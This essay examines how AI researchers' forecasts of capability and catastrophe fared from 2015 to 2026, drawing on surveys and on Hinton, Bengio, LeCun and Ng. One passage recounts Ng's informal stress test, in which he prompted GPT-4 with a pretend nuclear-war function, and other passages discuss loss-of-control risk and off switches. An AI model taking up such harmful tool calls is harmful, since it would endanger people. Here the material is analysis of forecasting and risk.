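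LeCun had warned that deep learning might stop progressing, as five earlier methods had, but it had not stopped by late 2026. Shane Legg, who was already worried, had given human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and that forecast was also still open. His date looks like one of the least likely to prove badly wrong among those that named researchers gave before or during the 2014–2015 warnings.

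### School essays, the Putnam and theorems

The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers contains more precise forecasts to score. Under its definition, a task was feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of choosing to. Some respondents gave the year by which a task would have a given chance of being feasible, and others gave the chance that it would be feasible by a given year. AI Impacts published the median answers to both versions of the question, which often differ by decades.

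| Task | Even odds, from people asked for a date | Even odds, from people asked for a chance | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2036 | Met in 2022–23 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2051 | 2066 | Met in late 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | Later than 2066 | Largely met in 2026 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 | 2026 | Met in 2020 on the usual 57 games |
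| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | About 2022 | Shortly before 2026 | Not met by 2022 |

The full wording of the essay question requires "high grades" and a text that will "pass plagiarism detectors". ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could write such essays. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and earned the top mark on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, an American high-school exam that includes essays. Plagiarism detectors in 2016 looked for copied passages, and a newly composed essay contains few. The software that schools later bought looks for AI writing instead. So respondents who gave a year were almost exactly right, while those who gave a probability for the same essay predicted it more than a decade too late.

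The Putnam is an annual mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, which had been public for a year. The best student had scored 90. A month later a system built by the start-up Axiom Math proved all twelve problems in the new contest, though some took it longer than the six hours students get. The survey set no time limit, so this result met its milestone, about nine and a half years after the survey rather than the 35 forecast. It also came before 2031, the year by which the median respondent gave the milestone a 10% chance.

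The wording for theorems is more demanding. A machine must "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that are publishable in top mathematics journals, and it must also think of the theorems. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward, and by October it had solved hundreds more important open problems, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). It has 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.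 The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

These results are clearly "publishable", and there were enough of them to count as "routinely". Whether the Riemann hypothesis was proved "autonomously" is less clear. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The requirement that machines think of the theorems is the least clearly met, because people had posed these problems, one of them 167 years earlier. But even if machines needed another ten years to meet it, the median forecast would still have been thirty years too late.

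A forecast of even odds by 2066 doesn't rule out a much earlier success. Respondents who named years gave the theorem task a 10% chance by 2026, and events with a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. The Putnam result makes luck a less convincing explanation, though the two tasks are so similar that they count as little more than one miss. Researchers also kept underestimating AI's progress in mathematics after language models became famous. Todd reports that a December 2024 survey of AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of the Millennium kind. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which gathers monthly forecasts from 339 experts, found a median 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. The AI critic Gary Marcus called such progress "pure fantasy" when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted it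 in July 2025.

The mathematics tasks alone make researchers' forecasts look more cautious than they were. Researchers came to think that their forecast for laundry, among others, had been too early. When Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, the predictions for 15 of the 18 tasks they compared with 2016 had moved later. Researchers had been too hopeful about a number of narrow tasks that seemed close, and far too cautious about the intellectual work that seemed most distant. The second error matters more here, because the apparent distance of the hardest tasks made the danger look remote.

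### Experts, company leaders, superforecasters and the public

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compared how well several groups forecast AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader who took "six months" in the leaders' predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

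| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
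| Yearly rate of revenue, OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's own two forecasts in the table were higher than most people's. He blames part of his error on misreading test scores. He says that a jump from 2% to 4%, which looks tiny, was the same "size" as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects two more points each period will predict 6%, 8% and 10% next, but if the score is doubling, the next figures are 8%, 16% and 32%. Even a person who follows a field closely can make this mistake, because the early results of a doubling process are poor in absolute terms.

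His ranking weakens an argument against the experts of 2015. Two advocates of safety research had pointed out that year that AI scientists were not specialists in forecasting. But forecasting specialists did worse than the AI experts in 2025 and 2026, so knowledge of the field evidently helped, though not enough.

AI Forecast Ledger seems to contradict Todd about the company leaders. By September 2026 it had judged five prominent predictions and marked four as missed, all because their dates were too early. They included one by Elon Musk, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and one that AI would write 90% of code. But the website scores whether a prediction came true by its deadline, while Todd looks at how far off the date was. A prediction that comes true eight months late is a miss on the website but does fairly well by Todd's measure. The website also covers the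 "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the boldest.

Todd has a stake in the result because he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and critics had accused him of believing the companies' hype. But he reports his own failed forecasts, including one that gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027. He also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by then. His review covers 18 months of unusually fast progress, so it can't show that experts always underestimate the pace of progress.

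### Pace and catastrophe

All these forecasts concern how fast AI would progress, so a researcher could have been wrong by decades and still be right that capable machines would be safe. AI had caused nothing like a catastrophe for humanity by late 2026, but this is weak evidence for the sceptics, because the worried side expected the danger to come from machines more capable than any that existed. Someone who gave human-level AI a 50% chance of ending in disaster and someone who gave it a 1% chance would both have expected no catastrophe before it arrived.

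The pace does weaken the argument, made in one version of Ng's Mars comparison, that there would be "plenty of time to figure it out". If safety research needed 20 years and had started in earnest in 2015, it would finish in 2035. By 2026 some insiders thought that was too late. Paul Christiano, an Anthropic researcher who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that leading figures in the field had backed him. Their warning is also a forecast, and nobody could check it yet.

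Ng's original reason, that he could not see how to work on the problem productively, has held up better. Language models gave safety researchers something to experiment on, which most had lacked in 2015. It is hard to say whether ten more years of theory would have helped as much.

### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times he had thought that machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but no longer did. When he explained his change of mind that spring, he repeatedly cited GPT-4 and PaLM, an earlier Google language model. PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, which Hinton had long regarded as a test of whether a machine understood language.

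He also had a more technical reason. The human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections and the largest language models had perhaps one trillion, yet GPT-4 knew far more facts than any person. Hinton concluded that the networks' way of learning might be better than the brain's, after decades of assuming the opposite. He said digital models also have an advantage in sharing knowledge, because thousands of copies can each learn something different and then exchange parameters, whereas people have to explain things to one another slowly.

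Ng had compared people and machines in 2015 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Hinton's. He inferred from the amount of text a translation program needed that people learn by a better method, while Hinton inferred from how much a model could store in each connection that the machine's method might be better. Both comparisons are correct as far as they go, because a language model uses data less efficiently than a person does and connections more efficiently. A researcher who wants to know how close machines are to people therefore has to decide which kind of efficiency matters. For a child, data is scarcer than connections, but a company can buy more data.

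By 2023, Hinton had changed his forecast of when advanced AI would arrive much more than his opinion about whether people could control it. That year he repeated the doubts about control he had voiced at the Royal Society in 2015, this time to a far larger audience, and he now expected the machines within perhaps 5 to 20 years.

Bengio told Knight in January 2016 that "our machines are dumb". In July 2023 he testified to a US Senate subcommittee that systems such as ChatGPT had surprised him and many others. He said he had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it might come within a few years or a couple of decades. By then he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In May 2023 he and Hinton also signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear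 war. Bengio had also signed the January 2015 letter, which mentioned neither extinction nor a pause.

Both men were describing their own motives after the event, in a year when newspapers were full of ChatGPT and other people's warnings, and they may have underrated the effect of that publicity. But they had also lived through the publicity of 2014 and 2015 without publicly moving their forecasts earlier. The 2012 ImageNet result had not persuaded Hinton that the danger was near, although it came from his own group, and he changed his mind only because of later systems that could use language.

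### LeCun and Ng do not

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from the period after ChatGPT, he admitted that the success of language models had surprised him and others in the field. He nevertheless thought they were an "off-ramp" from the highway to truly intelligent machines, and that making them bigger and training them on more data would not lead to human intelligence. In 2014 he had used a similar image, of a highway with a brick wall at the end.

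Progress over the next three years counted against that view, though LeCun has a narrow defence. Todd lists four drivers of that progress: larger-scale training on text, reinforcement learning, letting a model compute for longer before it answers, and software that lets it act as an agent. LeCun could say that bigger models alone had not been enough. But the other three methods built on language models rather than replacing them, which is evidence against calling language models an off-ramp.

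He made both old and new arguments about the danger itself. The old one was that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. Orangutans are clever, he said, but they are not social animals and have no desire to rule anyone. As in 2015, this does not answer the worry about instrumental aims, which a machine could have without any desire for power.

His newer argument compared AI with jet aircraft. He said nobody in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people in it and sent it across the ocean without testing it. Airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering, he argued, and people who declare AI unsafe are judging a machine that nobody yet has a good design for. The comparison assumes that early failures would be small enough to learn from. TIME added a note that the trial and error behind aviation safety had killed thousands of passengers. Humanity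 survived those crashes, but he and Hinton disagree about whether it would survive an equivalent failure of a superintelligence.

LeCun also proposed that engineers hard-wire objectives into a system so that it cannot produce an output that breaks its guardrails. He thought designing the guardrails would be somewhat like writing laws for people. This is a serious research proposal, and it goes well beyond his comparison to a car without brakes. Its weak point is that somebody has to list everything the guardrails should protect, a problem Stuart Russell had already identified. Laws also leave things out, and they work partly because courts and police can restrain people who exploit the gaps.

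LeCun kept his view of language models. In late 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta, Facebook's parent company, to found a start-up that would build systems able to learn how the physical world behaves. But his timeline for advanced AI had shortened. In 2016 he had put any risk at least a few decades away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites an October 2024 post in which he wrote that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade".

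Ng's reasons became more political. In October 2023 he told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Two months later he wrote in his newsletter that he had tried to make GPT-4 kill everyone. He gave it a pretend function for starting a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions, and suggested that people caused them. Over many attempts it never called the function and instead returned ideas such as a publicity campaign.

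In 2015 Ng had said that he did not know how to work on the problem, but he had now run a small experiment on it. The result is evidence against the crude fear that a machine will take any instruction literally. George of Vicarious had predicted something similar, arguing that a clever machine would grasp what a request really meant. But OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests, and Ng's prompts described an obvious atrocity, so the experiment shows little about a more capable system or a less obvious harm. Ng remained skeptical that human-level AI was imminent, telling an audience of start-up founders in 2025 that it was overhyped and that for a long time people would be able to do many things that AI could not.

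### What AI authors said from 2022 on

The survey of 2016 became a series, and the nearly identical questions allow a comparison over time.

| Survey | Respondents | Even odds of machines doing every task better and more cheaply | Chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | Median 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | Median 5%, mean 14% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | Median 5%, mean 9% |

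The forecast dates barely moved in the six years to 2022, then came forward by 13 years in the sixteen months to October 2023, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. Grace and colleagues also widened the survey from two publication venues to six, but respondents from the new venues had similar opinions to the rest. The forecast for the automation of every job also came forward, from 2164 to 2116, but remained oddly distant.

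In the last column, the median stayed at 5% and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, as Rose-Hulman's *Thousand Authors*, a set of class slides on the 2023 survey, also notes. These figures should have risen if concern had simply followed capability. Views about what would happen after human-level AI also changed little. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines vastly better than people at every profession would follow within two years, and the median estimate for thirty years rose only from 50% to 60%.

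But that 5% is conditional on human-level AI arriving, and researchers had come to expect it sooner. Someone who accepted the median risk and the combined forecast of arrival dates would have put the chance of catastrophe at one in 40 by 2061 in the first survey, and by 2047 in the third. The share of researchers who wanted more safety research also rose, from 48% in 2016 to about 70% in 2023. Apparently, more of them thought it was time to prepare for human-level AI, though they had not become more afraid of it as such.

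The level of fear researchers reported still depended on how the question was worded. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods gives a 2023 median of 5% on most versions of the extinction question and 10% on one. On a version that asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The same paper reports a mean of 50.5% on an adapted version given to the audience at a Harvard event before the talks began, though that figure mostly reflects who attends such events. Between 38% and 51% of the surveyed researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the question, and the gaps between versions lend the objection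 some support.

A larger survey with different questions found less concern among researchers. University College London polled 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, and Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw them as about equal and 9% saw more risks. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reported that only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5%, expect good results on the whole, and spend more time worrying about disinformation.

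Researchers were more alarmed in the most recent studies, though these covered narrower groups. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 and titled the results *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics in the group were more sceptical about explosive growth than people at the leading companies. This difference is only a hint, given the small sample, but it runs against the pattern that Khatchadourian described in 2015, when the people closest to the technology seemed the least worried.

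In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the companies that build the most capable models signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. They saw "a real risk" that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to deliberately slow AI progress, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. One signatory, Stephanie Chan, wrote that after a decade in AI she was still surprised every few months by the speed of progress, however often she revised her predictions. The statement is not evidence of what the employees who didn't sign it thought.

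In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The 2016 survey had not asked about that, so we can't tell how much the share grew. But most of its respondents had put other problems in AI ahead of Russell's, so it would have been surprising if a majority had favoured slowing down.

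### The same systems, different conclusions

LeCun told TIME that he and Hinton had come to disagree because Hinton thought language models were smarter than LeCun did and was more hopeful that they would lead to human-level AI. In LeCun's account, Hinton therefore "realized, all of a sudden" that superintelligence was something to worry about. LeCun added that he also rejected the idea that an intelligent system would want to take over.

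The second difference now looks more important than the first. By late 2024 LeCun expected human-level AI in several years or a decade. That overlaps with the 5 to 20 years Hinton gave in 2023, but only Hinton was alarmed.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if human-level AI arrives, and a colleague puts it at 0.1%. New results then persuade both to raise their estimate of the chance that human-level AI arrives within 20 years from 5% to 60%. The first researcher's estimate of the chance of catastrophe in that period rises from 1% to 12%, which might well lead him to leave his job and talk to newspapers. The colleague's rises from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 1,700. Both have learned the same thing about the technology, but the colleague can reasonably stay calm unless somebody changes his mind about the 0.1%.

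Hinton's history fits the first case well, because he had voiced the fear about control eight years before he thought it urgent. Bengio's fits less well, because the worries he named in 2016 were more immediate, such as military uses and lost jobs. The new systems may have changed both numbers for him.

Four famous researchers are a small sample, and they are famous partly for disagreeing. Their histories show that a capability result can alarm an expert who helped produce it, while an equally qualified expert is surprised by the same result but stays calm. They also suggest that a result has to cross some threshold to cause alarm, and that the threshold differs between researchers. For Hinton it was language. LeCun has said that language is not enough and is now working on machines that understand the physical world. If he succeeds, he will have met his own condition for human-level AI,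 and safety will depend on his guardrails.

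## Why were people close to the results less alarmed?

Most of the machine-learning researchers who answered the 2016 survey accepted that Russell had identified a real problem, and most thought it could wait. Some possible explanations for their calm are more flattering than others. They may have known better than outsiders how limited their systems were, or remembered earlier AI booms that had ended badly. They may also have had careers to protect, or never have encountered the argument they were rejecting. Several of these explanations could be true at once, even of one person, but they lead to different predictions, and there is evidence about some of those predictions.

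### What researchers saw every day

People who train neural networks see all the failures, while the public mainly sees the demonstrations that worked. Suleyman appealed to this difference at a 2015 conference, where he called talk of a superintelligent machine making its own decisions absurd and said there were engineers in the room "who know how difficult it is to get any input into these systems". *Truth in the ‘Killer Robots’ Angle?* (Rahtz, 2017), an essay for an AI researchers' newsletter, quotes his remarks.

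Rahtz, who worked in Zurich, had changed his mind in a similar way about self-driving trucks. He had expected them to put drivers out of work soon. Then he learned that in 2015 a single talented hacker had taken roughly a month to build a car that could drive itself about as well as the famous demonstrations. Tesla replied that it was relatively easy to make such a system 99% correct and vastly harder to make it 99.9999% correct. Going from one error in a hundred to one in a million means removing 9,999 of every 10,000 errors. Anyone who has tried to make that kind of improvement knows that a dependable product can come many years after a demonstration.

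If researchers were calm because they saw these limits, their calm should have faded as the systems improved. Hinton's and Bengio's did once language models arrived. LeCun and Ng saw the same improvements and stayed calm, so they must have had other reasons as well. In 2015, Shane Legg and Ilya Sutskever knew the limits of deep learning as well as anyone, yet both had written about the possible danger. Working with weak systems every day evidently made it easier to be calm, but it didn't make everyone calm. It was also a poor guide to how fast the weaknesses would disappear, as the researchers' forecasts for mathematics later showed.

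### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the more general question of how people's uncertainty about a technology varies with their distance from it. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) argued that uncertainty is lowest at a middle distance, which is the trough of the title, rather than among the people closest to the technology. His best-known example is nuclear missiles, and he had earlier written a history of their guidance. The people who produce the knowledge about a missile's accuracy have some doubts, because they know how much judgement goes into the figures. Those a little further away, who rely on the missile or are committed to the programme but don't do the tests, have the fewest doubts. The most doubtful people are a long way off, and distrust the institutions behind the missile or favour a rival technology.

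To apply this to AI, suppose the uncertainty is about how powerful AI would become. Ng and LeCun produced the knowledge and doubted that their methods would lead to human-level AI. Musk had invested in AI companies and Gates had co-founded a software company, so both belong in the middle, among people committed to the technology who did not train the networks themselves. They were more confident that AI would become powerful, and therefore more worried. Hubert Dreyfus, who had refused to fill in Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, belongs at the far end with the strongest doubts. Hawking fits less well, since he neither built AI nor sold it.

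On the question of whether people can keep a very capable machine under control, whether MacKenzie's curve fits depends on who counts as a producer of knowledge. LeCun and George built AI systems and trusted engineers to catch dangerous mistakes, so the curve seems to fail if they count as producers. But neither had produced any knowledge about controlling superintelligence. The little that existed came from people like Legg, Russell and Omohundro, who did have doubts, so the curve fits if producers are defined that way. A pattern this flexible can't tell us much about why a particular researcher was calm.

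Myanna Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, raised a similar objection. She found it difficult to separate producers of knowledge from users, because many groups contribute to a climate model and each relies on the others' work. She also disputed the assumption that producers are the best judges of their own models, because some users were sometimes better at seeing the shortcomings. Her subjects were not all overconfident, and the climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Behind the climate hype*, that "The more you know about models, the less you trust them". Working closely with a technology can increase a person's doubts about it or reduce them. In deep learning, researchers shared code and datasets and built on one another's networks, so most of them were producers and users at once.

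How certain an expert sounds also depends on who is listening. Christley, Mort and colleagues (2013), in *Wrong, but Useful*, interviewed 24 scientists, policy-makers and advisers and read official documents, mostly about Britain's foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001. They compared a scientific paper with a report for a government department that came out the following year and shared one of its authors. According to the paper, its model could in many cases "predict exactly which farms would become infected", but according to the report, results for single farms were so uncertain that they were of limited use. Since the same scientist was an author of both, what Ng and LeCun told reporters in 2015 is only a rough guide to what they would have written in a private forecast.

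### Memories of disappointment

Researchers may also have been calm because they had heard before that machines would soon think, and each time funding had collapsed. In 2013 LeCun complained that hype had killed AI four times, and he listed five methods that had disappointed their inventors. If this explanation is right, older researchers should have been calmer than younger ones, because they had lived through the collapses.

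The 2016 survey offers little support for the idea that memories of AI winters made researchers cautious, at least in their forecasts, since seniority did not predict those forecasts. The median respondent had started around 2010, shortly before the boom and too late to remember a winter. Young researchers could still have learned the history from their teachers, which would spread the same caution across all ages. But the deep-learning pioneers also remembered that the field had been wrong about neural networks, which they had worked on for years while most researchers expected little from them.

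A record of failure also does not justify much confidence that the next attempt will fail. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula that starts from complete ignorance, estimates the chance of success on the next attempt as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *s* is the number of successes and *n* the number of attempts. After five failed methods, it gives deep learning a one in seven chance of success. This figure is only illustrative, because the five methods were not repeated trials of the same thing. Still, a one in seven chance would be too high to justify ignoring the consequences of success, even though it would be a good reason to discourage hype.

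The memory of lost funding probably explains more about what researchers said than about what they believed. Someone who thinks the field once lost its funding because of broken promises will play down progress to a reporter, whatever he privately expects.

### Had they met the argument?

Many of the replies in 2015 concerned sentience or evil intent, but Bostrom's argument requires neither. Alexander noticed a related misunderstanding in the articles he criticised on Slate Star Codex. The sceptics in them kept saying that human-level AI was nowhere near and that it would be idiotic to demand bans on AI research. He agreed with both points, and said the leaders of the AI-risk movement did too. Rahtz found the same misunderstanding in January 2017 in a report to the US Department of Defense by JASON, a group of scientific advisers. JASON called the claimed existential threats "at best uninformed"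 and pointed out that there was no sign of a revolution in general AI. Rahtz replied that the concern had never depended on such a revolution being near.

These replies are weaker evidence of ignorance than they look, because the questions were often poor. A researcher who talks about killer robots when asked about them may still know Bostrom's argument well, and finding out required asking researchers what they knew.

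*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS), and received 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship that also supported Field. Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, then rated their agreement with nine statements, which Field had based on objections that researchers raised in 42 earlier interviews. Field defined "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

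| Statement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

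Many respondents did not know the argument. Bostrom's point about intermediate aims is usually called "instrumental convergence", and 63% had never heard the term or knew it only by name. Another 21% knew the idea fairly well or well. Field's abstract wrongly describes this 21% as the only ones who had heard of it. People who knew the idea better were less likely to think catastrophic risks were overstated. Field also asked about "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the people who knew that idea well, 15% thought we could always turn a badly behaved AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

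Field's evidence is thin for his conclusion that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion (0.23² ≈ 0.05). The other comparison is between people who knew scalable oversight well and people less familiar with it, and including safety researchers inflates the 26-point gap in how many trusted the off switch. About 26 people knew scalable oversight well, and about four of them trusted the off switch. If ten of the 26 were safety researchers and none of those ten trusted it, then 25% of the others who knew the idea did, and the gap would shrink to 16 points.

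Worry may also come before the reading, since people who already fear a catastrophe have more reason to study one. Field tested the effect of reading in a small experiment within his survey, which randomly assigned each respondent one of four passages. One came from Russell's essay about Rutherford and Szilard, two were other warnings, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention extinction. When respondents rated the nine statements again, their answers shifted slightly towards concern, but too little for Field to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, though it would probably have detected a large one.

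He also found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning itself. His results therefore fit two explanations equally well. People may have been calm because they did not know the argument, since the calm respondents were less familiar with safety terms, or because they understood the systems, since the worried respondents were less familiar with technical terms. The two attitudes also overlapped. Since 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks overstated, at least a fifth must have held both views.

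Bengio is the clearest counterexample. In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalled evaluating a draft of Russell's 2019 book on keeping control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument, but carefully reading a whole book by its best-known advocate did not change his view that AI research was on a good course.

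### Experts and the public

Experts are calmer than the public about many technologies. Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes a study in which people ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, while a group of risk experts put it twentieth. The experts' judgements closely followed the number of deaths per year, whereas other people also considered how dreadful or uncontrollable a danger seemed. Experts have an advantage where such figures exist. Nobody had them for superintelligence in 2015, so AI researchers could not claim the same advantage.

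In 2024 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,410 US adults, weighted to represent the country, and 1,013 experts who had written or presented work at any of 21 AI conferences. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The expert figure represents only those who replied, and many of them may never have trained a neural network, because some of the conferences dealt with business, policy or ethics.

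Men were more enthusiastic than women in both groups, so an expert sample with a large majority of men could exaggerate the gap. The Pew Research Center's full report gives the figures needed to check this.

| Group | More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| Male experts | 53% | 11% |
| Female experts | 30% | 24% |
| Men in the general public | 15% | 46% |
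| Women in the general public | 7% | 55% |

Even female experts were twice as likely as men in the general public to be excited, and about half as likely to be mainly concerned. The balance of men and women therefore can't explain the difference between experts and the public, though gender clearly mattered among the experts.

The experts shared some of the public's worries. They were about as worried as the public about inaccurate information from AI (70% against 66%) and equally worried about biased decisions (55% each). They were much less worried about jobs in general, with 25% highly concerned about losses compared with 56% of the public. But when asked about truck drivers, a more specific question about what machines would soon be able to do, 62% of the experts expected fewer jobs, compared with 33% of the public. Ng had singled out the same occupation in 2015.

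Pew's main results therefore resemble Slovic's. But Pew's results concern AI in daily life and at work, date from a decade after the researchers dismissed the warnings, and don't compare how likely experts and the public thought human extinction was. Nobody asked both groups even Pew's questions in 2015.

### Interest and reputation

In February 2015 Bloomberg described an organised effort by people in AI to calm the public. Etzioni complained that the warnings had "impugned" the field, and feared that they would lead to limits like those on stem-cell research. (In 2001 the US government had restricted federal money for work on embryonic stem cells.) In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) wrote that several senior researchers responded to a paper on how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI by telling its authors they were worried about the effect on funding. Yampolskiy, a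 computer scientist who is close to certain that AI will end in catastrophe, concluded that AI developers have an unquestionable conflict of interest, and compared the industry's position with that of tobacco and oil companies.

Both episodes show that some researchers wanted to protect the field, but not that anyone hid a fear. A researcher who sincerely thought the warnings were wrong and expected them to produce bad laws would have campaigned against them just as Etzioni did. Tobacco companies are a poor comparison in this respect because they had evidence that their product was killing people, while AI researchers in 2015 had no comparable evidence to conceal.

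If reputation kept researchers quiet, they should have sounded more worried when nobody could identify them. The 2016 survey was anonymous, and its respondents did express more worry than the press coverage conveyed. Concern for reputation may therefore explain some of the difference between the interviews and the survey, but it does not explain why most respondents ranked Russell's problem below others.

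A second test is to compare experts by employer. Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) found in *Intuitive Toxicology* that toxicologists in industry judged chemicals to be more benign than those in universities and government did. The evidence for a similar split in AI is weaker. McClain and colleagues reported that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. But the company experts were judging their own kind of employer, and people can trust their colleagues without thinking the technology is safe. Field asked about catastrophic risk itself and found that people in industry agreed slightly more than academics that the danger was overstated, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale. He had only about 18 respondents from industry, so chance alone could easily produce that difference.

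The heads of AI companies have more money at stake than anyone, yet some of them don't sound calm. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Musk, who by then ran the AI company xAI, had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at roughly 10–25% in interviews. They kept building AI anyway. LeCun, who was then at Meta, put the chance at about zero. A financial interest in AI evidently doesn't force people to deny the danger, but it may help them live with it, as the pleasure of discovery did for Hinton in 2015.

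Self-interest can also lead people to raise the alarm. Ng accused big technology companies of this in 2023, and organisations that work on AI risk depend on donors who take the risk seriously. Since self-interest can explain both Altman's alarm and LeCun's calm, it is not much use as an explanation until someone says in advance which view a given person's interests should favour.

A researcher could also believe the danger was real and do nothing about it without deceiving himself. *Why Don't AI Researchers Panic?* (2017), a blog post about the 2016 survey, describes someone who sees a 5% risk of extinction, thinks he has a 0.01% chance of preventing it, and expects a 50% risk of losing his job if he switches to safety research. His chance of making the difference is 5% of 0.01%, or one in 200,000. The switch makes sense only if he values humanity's survival at least 100,000 times as much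 as his job. The writer thought researchers should value it that much, but would not be surprised if many did not.

### Bengio on looking away

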